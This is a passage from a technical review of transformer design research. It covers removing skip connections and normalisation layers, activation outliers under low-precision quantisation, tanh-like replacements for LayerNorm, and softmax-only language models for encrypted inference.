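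Ji and colleagues also tried QK normalisation, which controls the scores by rescaling each query and key vector to a standard length. When this replaced the depth-dependent factor, the loss got stuck near 7.4 within a few hundred steps. The unmodified skipless models of He and colleagues had stalled at about 7.5 with the same vocabulary size. Ji and colleagues point out that QK normalisation doesn't make the scores vary with depth. But they say the depth-dependent factor further improves convergence, so its absence alone doesn't explain why training stalled so early.

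### Why skips preserve outliers

The study uses excess kurtosis to measure the outliers that increase rounding error. For a variable $v$ with mean 0 and variance 1, this is $\mathbb{E}[v^4]-3$. It is zero for a Gaussian and large when a few entries are much bigger than the rest.

A token with 768 entries, of which one is 27.7 and the others are zero, has an excess kurtosis of about 765. Multiplying it by an orthogonal matrix whose entries all have magnitude $1/\sqrt{768}$ spreads the outlier evenly over all the coordinates, so every output entry is 1 or −1. More generally, if the $d$ inputs are independent with excess kurtosis $\gamma_x$, each output is a sum of many small contributions and its excess kurtosis is only $\gamma_x/d$. The MLP's nonlinear function keeps producing outliers, but the next matrix spreads them out again.

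With a skip connection, the output is the original token plus the mixed one. The large entry is now about 28.7 or 26.7, and the others are still 1 or −1, so the outlier has survived. If the variance of the branch is $m$ times that of the skip path, the formula that Ji and colleagues derive for a wide network becomes approximately

$$\gamma_y \approx \frac{\gamma_x}{(1+m)^2}.$$

This explains why outliers persist, but not why they grow. With $m=1$, a single skip cuts the excess kurtosis to a quarter. Adding 48 independent Gaussian branches, each with the variance of the original token, would reduce it from 765 to about 0.3. The growth must therefore come from how training changes the branches, for example by making many of them add to the same coordinates.

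After 50,000 steps, the average excess kurtosis across layers was 23,142 in the model with skips and AdamW, but 186 in the model with skips and KL Shampoo. When Ji and colleagues applied the full recipe to a model with skips, the average fell to 115. Removing the skips and changing nothing else lowered it to 0.01. Changing the optimiser therefore accounted for a large part of the reduction, but only the models without skips had nearly Gaussian activations.

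### Accuracy at low precision

Ji and colleagues tested the models on eight sets of common-sense questions without further training. BF16 is the 16-bit format used in training, and W8A6 means eight-bit weights and six-bit activations. Random guessing would give an average accuracy of about 0.35.

| Model | BF16 | W8A8 | W8A6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 194M, skips, AdamW | 0.449 | 0.369 | 0.380 |
| 194M, skips, KL Shampoo | 0.452 | 0.402 | 0.348 |
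| 194M, skips, KL Shampoo, orthogonal initial weights | 0.449 | 0.438 | 0.353 |
| 194M, skipless, full recipe | 0.435 | 0.429 | 0.414 |
| 730M, skips, KL Shampoo | 0.484 | 0.362 | 0.349 |
| 730M, skipless, full recipe | 0.457 | 0.456 | 0.350 |

At full precision, the smaller skipless model was 1.7 percentage points behind the best model with skips. This is a sizeable gap, because the better model was only about 10 points above chance. However, the skipless model lost very little at W8A8 and remained well above chance at W8A6, where the models with skips did little better than chance.

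The third row weakens the case for removing skips, because with eight-bit activations, a model that kept its skips and started from orthogonal weights was slightly more accurate than the skipless one. At 194 million parameters, removing skips therefore has a distinct advantage only with six-bit activations.

The larger models have twice the width but the same 24 layers. Training remained stable, and the skipless model lost almost no accuracy at W8A8, while the model with skips fell close to chance. At W8A6 both were no better than chance. The gap at full precision also widened, from 1.7 points to 2.7. Ji and colleagues tested orthogonal weights in a model with skips only at the smaller size, so it isn't clear how much such weights would have reduced the difference at W8A8.

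The recipe is slow mainly because of the optimiser. On four H100 GPUs, the smaller skipless model ran at 1.70 steps per second, compared with 4.77 for the model with skips and AdamW. With KL Shampoo, the model with skips was even slower, at 1.56. With Muon, the skipless model ran at 4.60 steps per second but ended with a higher loss. Removing the skips reduced memory use by nearly 10%.

The larger model has 730 million parameters, many more than He and Hofmann's simplified models, though 24 layers is still a modest depth. *DuoJEPA* (2026) later used the initialisation in a single skipless layer that translates between image and text representations. The layer has no skip connection so that the model can't simply pass its input through unchanged. Adding more skipless layers didn't improve the results.

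*Orthogonal Self-Attention* removes both skip connections and normalisation, but replaces softmax attention. It reports that its model generalised as well as a standard vision transformer and trained almost as fast. The test used only MNIST, an easy set of handwritten digits.

### Merging weight matrices

Graef (2024), in *KV-weights are all you need for skipless transformers*, points out that some weight matrices in a transformer with neither skips nor normalisation follow each other directly, so one can multiply them together in advance. This is also an exact saving, and it isn't available to ordinary models.

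The attention output matrix $W^O$ comes just before the MLP's first matrix $W^U$, so the single matrix $W^OW^U$ can replace both. The query matrix $W^Q$ can be merged into $W^D$, the last matrix of the previous block's MLP. If $u$ is the activation inside that MLP, the incoming token is $uW^D$ and its query is $uW^DW^Q$, so replacing $W^D$ with $W^DW^Q$ makes the previous block output the query itself. The keys and values are computed from the original token, so $W^K$ must become $(W^Q)^{-1}W^K$ and $W^V$ must become $(W^Q)^{-1}W^V$. The network computes the same function with $2d^2$ fewer weights per block.

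A skip connection would prevent both steps because it adds the incoming token, in its original form, to the attention output between $W^O$ and $W^U$. Normalisation also interferes because multiplying a token by $W^Q$ generally changes its length.

For a model with the dimensions of Mistral-7B, Graef calculates that the merger would remove 15% of the weights. Generating text one sequence at a time could then be up to 1.17 times faster if reading the weights from memory is the bottleneck. This model is hypothetical, since Mistral-7B itself has both skips and normalisation. Ji and colleagues' skipless models would have to lose their normalisation layers before the merger, which Graef suggests doing by fine-tuning.

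Removing only the query weights may also give part of the saving. Karbevski and Mijoski (2025) trained small GPT-style models from scratch without query weights, and these matched the standard models despite having fewer parameters.

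## Removing normalisation while keeping skip connections

Removing normalisation layers from a transformer that keeps its skip connections can do much less harm than removing the skip connections. With skip connections but no normalisation, activations grow with depth. Normalisation slows this growth and makes each later residual branch contribute a smaller share of the total. Other methods can have both effects, and researchers have used one to train language models with up to 70 billion parameters.

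### What normalisation does to the branches

*Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks* (De and Smith, 2020) explained this for image networks with batch normalisation, which rescales each feature using its mean and variance over a batch of examples. Roughly the same calculation applies to Pre-LN transformers. At initialisation, a branch's output is uncorrelated with its input, so the variances of the skip and the branch add. Without normalisation, the two variances are equal, so the total doubles at every branch. If normalisation first resets the branch's input to a variance of 1, each branch adds only 1 to the total.

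The table follows a token with a starting variance of 1 through 24 branches.

| Method | Variance after 12 branches | Variance after 24 | Last branch's share of the total | Original input's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No normalisation | 4,096 | 17 million | 50% | 0.000006% |
| Normalised branch inputs | 13 | 25 | 4% | 4% |
| Branches multiplied by $1/\sqrt{24}$ | 1.6 | 2.7 | 4% | 38% |
| Sum divided by $\sqrt2$ after each branch | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.000006% |

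Dividing by $\sqrt2$ stops the growth completely, but every branch still supplies half of the result. De and Smith tested these options on CIFAR-10 with convolutional networks. Dividing by $\sqrt2$ gave 88.9% accuracy at 100 layers, compared with 94.7% for batch normalisation, and training failed at 1,000 layers. Dividing the branches by the square root of the number of blocks gave 94.2% at both depths. The branches therefore have to be small relative to the skips, even when the activations stay at a constant size. Noci and colleagues needed the same scaling to keep tokens distinct in transformers with skips.

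In 2019, Hongyi Zhang and colleagues had already trained deep networks without normalisation using Fixup, which shrinks the initial weights of the branches and adds learned scalar biases. De and Smith's method, SkipInit, multiplies each branch by a learned scalar that starts at zero or a small value. ReZero, from the same year as SkipInit, also starts the scalar at zero, and its inventors used it to train very deep transformers.

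These methods set the scale only at the start of training. *Transformers without Normalization* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared two of them, Fixup and SkipInit, with LayerNorm on ViT-Base, which has about 86 million parameters. Both needed much lower learning rates to avoid divergence. On ImageNet-1K, Fixup reached 77.2% and SkipInit 74.1%, against 82.3% for LayerNorm. Initial scaling doesn't always do this much worse than normalisation, though. The Shaped Transformer matched a Pre-LN model at 24 blocks using weighted skips and no normalisation, after its changes to attention had faded out.

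### Dynamic Tanh

Zhu and colleagues replaced every normalisation layer with a function that acts on each entry separately:

$$\mathrm{DyT}(x) = \gamma\tanh(\alpha x)+\beta.$$

The scale $\alpha$ is one learned number per layer, while $\gamma$ and $\beta$ have one learned value per feature, as in LayerNorm. Tanh always lies between $-1$ and $1$, so each branch's input stays bounded however large the running sum becomes. Each branch therefore adds roughly constant variance, much as it does under Pre-LN.

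The choice of tanh came from plots of LayerNorm's inputs and outputs in trained vision and speech models. LayerNorm is linear within each token, so each token plots as a straight line, and the line is flatter for tokens with larger entries. In the deeper layers, these lines together form an S-shaped curve like tanh. About 99% of the entries were in the nearly linear middle of the curve, and LayerNorm squashed the extreme ones.

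An S-shaped curve also appears if one changes a single entry $x$ and holds the rest of the token fixed. If $R$ is the sum of the squares of the other entries, RMSNorm gives

$$\frac{\sqrt d\,x}{\sqrt{x^2+R}},$$

which levels off at $\sqrt d$. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) proposes an element-wise function with this inverse-square-root shape and shows that it treats outliers more like normalisation than tanh does.

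DyT can't adjust to each token, since $\alpha$ is the same for all of them. But in trained models, $\alpha$ closely followed the inverse of the standard deviation of the layer's inputs, so it supplied much of the rescaling that normalisation would have done. The squashing by tanh was also essential for stable training. When Zhu and colleagues replaced tanh with the identity but kept $\alpha$, ViT-Base reached 61.0% accuracy and then diverged.

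In their largest test, they trained LLaMA models with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens. At every size, the final training loss was at most 0.01 higher than with RMSNorm, and the average score on 15 language tasks was the same as with RMSNorm. At 7 billion parameters, DyT cut total inference time by 7.8% and training time by 8.2%.

Most of the other models worked with an initial $\alpha$ of 0.5, but for the language models Zhu and colleagues had to add a learned scalar after the embedding layer and tune the initial $\alpha$ separately for attention and for the other layers. The best values were 0.8 and 0.2 for the 7-billion-parameter model, and 0.2 and 0.05 for the largest. Another group's paper, *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), reports that DyT worked in a one-billion-parameter LLaMA model with initial weights of standard deviation 0.02,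 but that other values gave much worse results on downstream tasks.

### Derf and the choice of function

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, searched for a better function than tanh. ViT-Base failed to train with a linear function, but reached 82.2% accuracy when that function was clipped at −1 and 1. The function doesn't strictly have to be bounded. The model also reached 82.2% with the inverse hyperbolic sine, which grows like a logarithm, but training diverged with $x^{2/3}$, which grows too quickly.

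The best candidate was the error function, a rescaled cumulative distribution function of a Gaussian. Their layer, Derf, also learns a shift $s$:

$$\mathrm{Derf}(x)=\gamma\,\mathrm{erf}(\alpha x+s)+\beta.$$

The inverse-square-root function scored 82.3%, below both erf and tanh, so imitating normalisation more closely didn't give better results.

The table compares the functions with each model's usual normalisation. FID measures the quality of generated images, and lower is better.

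| Model | Measure | Normalisation | DyT | Derf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | ImageNet accuracy (%) | 82.3 | 82.5 | 82.8 |
| ViT-Large | ImageNet accuracy (%) | 83.1 | 83.6 | 83.8 |
| DiT-XL, image generation | FID | 19.9 | 20.8 | 18.9 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large, speech | Validation loss | 1.92 | 1.91 | 1.90 |
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Validation loss | 2.94 | 2.97 | 2.94 |
| LLaMA 7B | Training loss | 1.59 | 1.60 | not tested |
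| LLaMA 70B | Training loss | 1.45 | 1.45 | not tested |

Chen and colleagues chose the error function partly for its ImageNet scores, so the speech and language results are a fairer test of it. On those tasks, its advantage over normalisation is tiny or absent.

They also measured each trained model's loss on the training data. Normalised models had the lowest loss in all ten comparisons, followed by Derf and then DyT. For ViT-Base the losses were 0.262, 0.268 and 0.271. Chen and colleagues therefore attribute Derf's better test scores to regularisation. A layer that can't adapt to each token fits the training data slightly less well, which can help when overfitting is a problem.

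In *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?*, Verma (2026) tested this idea by varying the amount of training text. In a GPT-2-style model with 64 million parameters, DyT lowered the validation loss by 27% when trained on one million tokens. With 118 million tokens, it raised the loss by 19%, from 3.63 to 4.31, which nearly doubles the perplexity. In a model with 3.78 billion parameters, also trained on 118 million tokens, DyT raised the loss by 28%.

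The improvement on one million tokens is less impressive than it looks. The LayerNorm model had memorised its training text, and its validation loss of 9.38 was not far below the 10.8 expected from uniform guessing. Stopping its training earlier might have reduced that loss by as much.

The increase in DyT's disadvantage on larger datasets is harder to reconcile with the LLaMA results. Verma notes that all these runs used fewer than two training tokens per parameter, far below the usual amount. But the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA model with DyT used only about three tokens per parameter and still matched the RMSNorm version. The tuning of $\alpha$ may be a better explanation, since increasing $\alpha$ steadily reduced DyT's disadvantage in Verma's runs.

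Two of Verma's six LLaMA-style runs with DyT also stalled near their starting loss. In a separate comparison, replacing the SwiGLU MLPs with a GELU-gated version let all three runs converge. Verma suggests that SwiGLU produces large activations, which push tanh into its flat range.

Byun, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent*, likewise call DyT fragile at depth. They add a data-driven bound on the input to keep tanh out of that range. Pretraining was on average 1.6% faster than with RMSNorm.

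### SaluNet

Zaied (2026), in *Geometry, Not Statistics*, replaces normalisation with a function called SALU:

$$\phi(x)=\frac{Sx}{\sqrt{W^2+x^2}}.$$

Each layer learns the maximum output $S$ and the width $W$ of the nearly linear region. SALU is the RMSNorm curve from above with $\sqrt d$ and $\sqrt R$ replaced by these learned constants. For large inputs, its slope falls as $1/|x|^3$, more slowly than the slopes of tanh and erf, so large entries pass back more gradient. At $x=5$, with $S=W=1$ and tanh and erf unscaled, the slopes are about 0.0075 for SALU, 0.00018 for tanh and $10^{-11}$ for erf.

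SaluNet models can also use SALU inside their activation functions. One such function, SWALU, multiplies its input by $\tfrac12(1+\phi(x))$, much as Swish multiplies its input by a sigmoid.

Zaied trained a seven-block vision transformer three times in each configuration. These are the mean accuracies, using a running average of each model's weights:

| Normalisation or replacement | Activation | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
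|---|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm | GELU | 91.4 | 68.7 |
| RMSNorm | GELU | not given | 67.9 |
| DyT | GELU | not given | 65.3 |
| SALU | GELU | 91.4 | 70.4 |
| SALU | SWALU | 91.9 | 70.1 |

SALU clearly helped on CIFAR-100, but on CIFAR-10 it made no difference unless the activation function changed too. The DyT models were initialised with $\alpha=1$, double the usual default, which may have reduced their performance.

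A larger SaluNet, the size of ViT-Base, reached 80.1% on ImageNet-1K. Zaied trained it once, with a small batch size, and didn't train a matching LayerNorm model. The score is below the 82.3% to 82.8% in the earlier table, but the training recipes differ too much to attribute the gap to SALU. SALU works at this scale, but there is no evidence yet that it improves on LayerNorm, and Zaied didn't test it on language models.

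### Why the replacements are sensitive to initialisation

If DyT and Derf limit the size of each branch, it is surprising that they need so much tuning. Alekseev (2026), in *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers*, traces the problem to gradients. The theory follows the average squared size of the derivative of one layer's activations with respect to an earlier layer's:

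$$\mathcal J^{l',l}=\frac{1}{Td}\,\mathbb E\left\lVert\frac{\partial h^{l'}}{\partial h^{l}}\right\rVert_F^2.$$

Here $h^l$ holds all the token vectors at layer $l$, and the expectation is over random initial weights. If $\mathcal J$ is large, gradients grow as they propagate back from layer $l'$ to layer $l$.

In the simplest version of the theory, each MLP multiplies $\mathcal J$ by one plus a term proportional to the average squared slope of the normalisation layer or its replacement. The variance of the activations, $q$, grows in proportion to depth in both architectures. LayerNorm divides every entry by $\sqrt q$, so its squared slope is $1/q$. A tanh-like function has a substantial slope only in a fixed range around zero. As the activations spread out, the fraction of entries in that range falls as $1/\sqrt q$, so the average squared slope also falls only as $1/\sqrt q$.

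At block $b$, the multiplier is therefore about $1+c/b$ for LayerNorm and $1+c/\sqrt b$ for a tanh-like function. With $c=1/2$, the product over 12 blocks is 4 for LayerNorm and 12 for the tanh-like function. Over 100 blocks, the products are 11 and about 6,200. The product grows as a power of the depth with LayerNorm, but like $e^{\sqrt{b/\lambda}}$ with the tanh-like function, where $\lambda$ depends on the weights and on $\alpha$. Alekseev calls this faster growth subcritical.

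The initial weights also matter more without LayerNorm. With LayerNorm, the exponent of the power law never exceeds 1, however large the weights are. For tanh-like functions, larger weights can make the growth arbitrarily steep. A smaller $\alpha$ slows the growth, but deeper networks need a smaller $\alpha$ to match Pre-LN.

The theory assumes very wide layers, uniform attention and tokens that are all equally similar to one another. In a 128-block vision transformer processing real images, its predictions for the middle and later blocks were typically within 25% of the measured values.

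Alekseev then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-100 for 10 to 20 epochs. Derf models trained more slowly as depth increased and eventually failed to train, though a smaller $\alpha$ allowed greater depths. The Pre-LN models learned at about the same rate at every depth. Derf was also more sensitive to the scale of the initial weights. A lower learning rate or longer warmup helped, and starting at $\alpha=0.1$ slowed learning considerably. Each setting had only one short run, so these experiments can show large differences in stability but can't establish differences in final accuracy.

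The predicted effect of depth fits the LLaMA results less well. Zhu and colleagues found that the best starting $\alpha$ depended on width but hardly changed between 8 and 64 layers. The width effect may still be compatible with the theory. If the initial weights have a standard deviation of 0.02 at every width, the combined scale of the two MLP matrices rises from 0.6 at width 768 to 6.6 at width 8,192, so wider models would need a smaller $\alpha$.

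Rank collapse can't explain why gradients are less stable with tanh-like functions than with LayerNorm, because these functions keep tokens more distinct. In the same theory, the cosine similarity between tokens approaches 1 under Pre-LN but settles below 1 with tanh-like functions. Once activations are large, a tanh-like function keeps little more than the sign of each entry, so two tokens with a similarity of 0.9 enter the next branch with a similarity of only 0.71.

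### Removing LayerNorm from trained models

A model might need normalisation during training but not afterwards. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed every LayerNorm from the four GPT-2 models, which have 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced each layer with

$$\mathrm{FakeLN}(x)=\gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\bar\sigma}+\beta,$$

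where $\mu$ is still the token's mean but $\bar\sigma$ is a constant, set to the average standard deviation over tokens. Subtracting the mean is a linear operation, so the whole layer can merge into the next weight matrix.

Removing all the normalisation layers at once ruined the models, so Baroni and colleagues removed them one at a time, with fine-tuning in between. They started with the layers before the MLPs, followed by those for queries and keys, those for values, and the final one. They also added a loss term to encourage all tokens to have similar standard deviations. The process took 300 to 800 steps, and exploding gradients still ruined some runs.

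In *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026) gradually turn all the chosen normalisation layers into fixed linear maps at the same time. The table gives losses on OpenWebText after fine-tuning.

| GPT-2 model | LayerNorm kept | All removed one at a time | All but the final one faded out | All faded out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
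| Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 3.058 | 3.069 |
| Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.755 | 2.772 |
| Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.628 | 2.623 |
| XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.514 | 2.531 |

The performance gap is small but seems to be lasting, since Baroni and colleagues found that longer fine-tuning didn't close it. Their XL model also failed badly on a few sequences from The Pile, a more varied dataset, which raised its average loss to 130. The median loss was 1.09, compared with 1.01 for the original model. After they excluded sequences with tokens that never occur in OpenWebText, the average was 2.40, close to the original model's. The XL models of Kanavalau and colleagues had average losses of 2.53 and 2.65 on the full dataset, so such failures are avoidable.

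*Effects on interpretability.* Baroni and colleagues hoped that simpler models would be easier to analyse. Direct logit attribution estimates how much one component, such as an attention head, contributes directly to the output. With LayerNorm the estimate is approximate, because removing a component also changes the standard deviation that divides the others. The average error was 49% in the original GPT-2 Small and zero without LayerNorm. Removing LayerNorm did not improve the accuracy of attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of changing an internal activation. Its errors probably come from other nonlinear parts of the network.

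In GPT-2 Medium, the first token's vector normally grows to a length of about 3,600, but without LayerNorm its length stayed between 300 and 500. The share of attention heads with at least 30% of their attention on the first token also fell, from 55% to 45%.

The new models were also overconfident. GPT-2 has a few "confidence neurons" that adjust how certain its predictions are through the final LayerNorm, and these no longer had any effect. Kanavalau and colleagues identify another likely cause. With a final normalisation layer, lengthening a token's vector doesn't change the loss. Without one, a model that already ranks the correct next token first can lower its loss by lengthening the vector, which makes the prediction more confident. They counter this with a penalty that keeps the vectors near a fixed length.

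### Whether normalisation is necessary

The GPT-2 results suggest that normalisation adds little to what a trained model can express, since replacing all of it with fixed linear maps raises loss on familiar text by at most 0.07. Normalisation also adapts to each token, which still helps somewhat with calibration and unusual inputs.

Training needs something to control the scale of the branches, as the divergence of ViT-Base with the identity function shows, but this doesn't have to be normalisation throughout training. Kanavalau and colleagues trained small models of 1 to 30 million parameters from scratch, using full normalisation for only the first 5% of training and then fading it out. The validation loss ended 0.7% to 1.8% higher. DyT, Derf, and He and colleagues' normalised skips do without normalisation layers from the start.

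With suitable scaling, normalisation isn't strictly necessary for expressiveness or training. Its main remaining advantage is that it adjusts the scale automatically as the weights change, so the same settings work across a wider range of depths and initial weights. This is hard to give up in large training runs, where finding the right $\alpha$ by trial and error is expensive.

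## Language models whose only nonlinearity is softmax

DyT and Derf replace normalisation layers with other nonlinear functions. Jha and Reagen instead removed the normalisation layers from GPT-2 small and then removed the MLP's activation function, leaving softmax as the only nonlinearity. The model kept its skip connections but diverged early in training. Rescaling the MLPs stopped the divergence, but the perplexity stayed 29% above that of the original model. Most of this gap comes from making the MLPs linear, which does almost as much harm in a model that keeps LayerNorm.

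### Why nonlinear operations are expensive on encrypted data

Inference on encrypted data, or private inference, hides the user's text from the server and the model's weights from the user. In the protocol Jha and Reagen used, the two parties can each hold one of two random-looking shares that add up to a secret number.

Linear operations fit this scheme because the parties can multiply each share by a weight and add the results later. This method fails for nonlinear functions such as ReLU. If the shares of 3 are 10 and −7, applying ReLU to each gives 10 and 0, which add up to 10 instead of 3. The parties have to work out the sign of the hidden number together without revealing the number, which takes several rounds of messages.

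ReLU needs one such comparison for each entry. GELU needs more work because the protocol approximates it with different polynomials on different ranges and must find which range each entry falls in. LayerNorm requires a reciprocal square root for every token, and softmax requires exponentials and a division.

For a 128-token input, GPT-2 small applies GELU to 4.7 million entries. Switching to ReLU cuts the communication for one output token from 25.3 to 9.4 gigabytes, and the time from 8.2 to 6.1 minutes. These totals imply that GELU needs roughly 35 times as much communication per entry as ReLU. Removing LayerNorm cuts another 2 gigabytes. With 512 input tokens, the original model takes 30.7 minutes and 145 gigabytes of communication.

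The absolute figures aren't quite consistent. At the stated bandwidth of 100 megabits per second, sending 25.3 gigabytes would take 34 minutes, or 17 if equal amounts travelled in both directions at once. One of the units is probably wrong, but this doesn't affect the ratios between models.

One can also change the softmax instead. *Encryption-Friendly LLM Architecture* uses Gaussian kernels in attention and reports 2.3 times faster inference on encrypted data.

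### Removing one operation at a time

Jha and Reagen trained each version from scratch on 2.1 billion tokens of Python code, in sequences of 128 tokens. They grouped the 144 attention heads by their entropy relative to the highest entropy of any head.

| LayerNorm | MLP activation | Perplexity | Increase | Entropy of the heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | GELU | 2.69 | – | about 90% in the middle half of the range |
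| yes | ReLU | 2.76 | 2.5% | about 90% in the middle half |
| yes | none | 3.38 | 25.6% | not given |
| no | GELU | 3.20 | 18.9% | 58% in the top quarter |
| no | ReLU | 2.94 | 9.2% | 23% in the top quarter |
| no | none | diverged | – | 45% in the top quarter, 33% in the bottom quarter |

The top quarter is a loose definition of "near the maximum". If the highest entropy is close to the ceiling of 3.88 set by causal masking, a head is in the top quarter if it spreads its attention evenly over at least about 40% of the tokens available to it. But Jha and Reagen also report that many heads in the softmax-only model, and in the GELU model without LayerNorm, were close to the maximum itself.

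Heads normally start with high entropy and become more selective during training. With entropic overload, many never specialise, and Jha and Reagen suggest that this wastes much of the model's capacity.

Overload is a poor guide to performance. Jha and Reagen found severe overload in only two versions, the GELU model without LayerNorm and the softmax-only model, but the model with LayerNorm and no activation function had the highest perplexity of all those that trained.

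The perplexities were in the same order for Pythia-70M, a smaller, six-layer language model. With 128-token sequences, removing the activation function raised perplexity by 27%. Removing LayerNorm raised it by 16% with GELU and by 6% with ReLU.

### Why ReLU does better without LayerNorm

GELU normally works slightly better than ReLU, but without LayerNorm, ReLU gave 8% lower perplexity. *ReLU's Revival* reports the same reversal. To test this further, Jha and Reagen used a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a slope, and made the slope trainable. When each layer had its own slope, the early layers first learned positive slopes and the deeper layers negative ones. All the slopes then moved close to zero, the value at which a leaky ReLU becomes an ordinary ReLU. A single slope shared by all the layers also ended near zero.

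Jha and Reagen suggest that ReLU helps neurons specialise in different regions of the input space. The size of the inputs may be a simpler explanation, because GELU is almost linear near zero, whereas ReLU has a kink there and is equally nonlinear at every scale.

With GPT-2's usual initial weights, the inputs to the activation function have a standard deviation of about 0.55 after LayerNorm, but only about 0.016 without it. The curved part of GELU is about 40% as large as the linear part for an input of 0.55, but only about 1% as large for an input of 0.016. A GELU model without LayerNorm therefore starts with almost linear MLPs, and its token vectors have to grow before the nonlinearity has much effect.

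This would also fit the entropy figures. Both models with severe overload lack LayerNorm and have MLPs that are linear or start out nearly linear. Small tokens alone don't seem to be enough to cause the overload, since the ReLU model starts with tokens of the same size and has far fewer heads in the top quarter.

### Three ways to stop the divergence

When Jha and Reagen removed ReLU as well, the loss soon became NaN ("not a number", the result of an invalid operation such as subtracting infinity from infinity). The last few layers reached NaN first. Most heads in the early layers were stuck near maximum entropy, while many in the deeper layers had entropy close to zero.

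Each of three changes to the MLPs prevented this:

- *Weight normalisation* writes each weight vector as $g\,v/\lVert v\rVert$, so that training adjusts its length $g$ separately from its direction.
- *Spectral normalisation* divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value, so that the matrix can't lengthen any vector.
- *Learned scaling* multiplies the skip path by $\beta$ and divides the MLP's output by $\alpha$, with trainable values for each layer.

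LayerNorm adds a lot of overhead because it needs each token's standard deviation, which depends on the secret input. The three alternatives depend only on the weights, so the server can compute the norms or scaling factors once, before it receives any prompt. They therefore add no nonlinear operation to inference.

Learned scaling gave a perplexity of 3.48, compared with 3.62 for spectral normalisation and 3.64 for weight normalisation. Only spectral normalisation guarantees that an MLP with its skip connection can at most double the length of a token's vector. Weight normalisation's $g$ and learned scaling's $1/\alpha$ can grow without bound. But in the trained model, $\alpha$ was much larger in the deeper layers, so training had shrunk their MLP outputs. Dividing by a large $\alpha$ also slows the MLP's updates, and slower updates had helped He and Hofmann's skipless models.

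All three methods left the early heads nearly uniform. With learned scaling, almost no heads remained in the bottom quarter of the entropy range and 55–60% were in the middle half, but 40–45% were still in the top quarter, about as many as in the model that diverged. One likely reason is that these methods restrain large activations in the deep layers but don't enlarge small tokens in the early ones, where the attention scores stay close to zero. Adding an entropy penalty with learned softmax temperatures reduced the overload and lowered the perplexity to 3.21.

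### Does extreme attention cause the divergence?

Jha and Reagen say that entropy collapse directly contributes to the instability. But growth of the token vectors could cause both the collapse and the instability. Attention scores scale with the square of the tokens' size, so if the tokens grow tenfold, the scores grow a hundredfold and attention becomes nearly one-hot. With further growth, the numbers overflow. LayerNorm stops token growth from raising the scores by resetting the tokens' size before they enter attention.

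Extreme attention is less able to cause growth by itself. Each head's output is a weighted average of value vectors, so it can't be longer than the longest of them, however sharp the attention is. Sharp attention removes some damping, since uniform attention over 128 unrelated tokens produces an output about 11 times shorter than one-hot attention. But for fixed weights, the bound on output length limits how much each layer can amplify its input, so unlimited growth requires the weights to grow too.

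The stabilisers act on the MLPs, not on the query and key weights, yet they eliminate entropy collapse in the deeper layers. This supports the view that growing activations precede entropy collapse.

Jha and Reagen also tried normalising only the query and key weights, and the result complicates this explanation. Training still finished, but with worse perplexity (3.89 with weight normalisation and 4.25 with spectral normalisation). Restraining either the MLPs or the attention scores was therefore enough to prevent divergence, which suggests that the two reinforce each other. Large tokens sharpen attention, and large query and key weights can increase the gradients flowing back through the scores, leading to larger updates elsewhere in the network.

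Jha and Reagen also removed MLPs from the stabilised model, starting with the deepest. Training remained stable after they removed six of the 12, and perplexity rose only from 3.48 to 3.54. Removing a seventh caused NaNs again, with entropy collapse in the last two layers. Removing the late MLPs should have made training more stable if they were the only source of growth, but removing an MLP presumably also removes its factors $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which would leave the late layers without any learned control over the size of the tokens.

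A cleaner test would use QK normalisation with a fixed scale, so that attention could not become one-hot, but let the tokens grow freely. If training still diverged, entropy collapse would not be necessary for divergence.

### What linear MLPs add

Without an activation function, $W^U$ and $W^D$ merge into a single 768-by-768 matrix with an eighth as many weights. Jha and Reagen trained a model with this merged matrix from scratch and got a perplexity of 3.48, compared with 3.50 for the unmerged version. Merging also reduced the time per output token from 5.7 to 4.8 minutes. Removing six MLPs lowered it to 4.2 minutes, about half the original time.

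In principle, one can remove the linear MLPs entirely without changing what the network can compute. In layer $l$, the MLP and its skip together multiply the tokens by

$$M_l = \beta_l I + \tfrac{1}{\alpha_l}W_l,$$

so the whole block is $X' = (X+\mathrm{MHA}(X))\,M_l$. Suppose every $M_l$ is invertible, and let $P = M_1M_2\cdots M_{l-1}$ be the product of these matrices over the previous layers. Writing the incoming tokens as $X = ZP$ gives

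$$X' = \big(Z + \mathrm{MHA}'(Z)\big)\,PM_l,$$

where $\mathrm{MHA}'$ uses the weights $PW^Q$, $PW^K$, $PW^V$ and $W^OP^{-1}$. The factor $PM_l$ plays the role of $P$ in the next layer. Repeating this step leaves a stack of attention layers with skip connections and one extra matrix before the output. As with Graef's merger of weight matrices, LayerNorm would prevent this.

Linear MLPs therefore can't make the model more expressive, but they can still affect how it trains. This is consistent with Jha and Reagen's observation that the early MLPs are essential for stability but most of the later ones can be removed.

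The model with LayerNorm and no activation function trained without diverging, but its perplexity was 26% above the original's. Removing LayerNorm as well and adding learned scaling raised perplexity by only another 3%, from 3.38 to 3.48. So once training is stable, the lack of LayerNorm has little effect on perplexity, and most of the remaining gap comes from the expressiveness lost by making the MLPs linear.

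Longer training didn't close the gap. On a dataset of books, the perplexity of the softmax-only model was 31% higher than the original's after 1.2 billion tokens and 34% higher after 4.8 billion. More layers may narrow the gap slightly, since on code it was 29% with 12 layers and 27% with 18.

The same simplifications worked less well in He and Hofmann's block, which has no attention skip and almost no value or output weights. With merged MLPs, its perplexity was 3.97, even though it kept one LayerNorm, and an unmerged version diverged at 18 layers. Jha and Reagen suspect that this design simplifies attention too much, since a model with linear MLPs relies more on attention.

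### Attention-only networks of the same size

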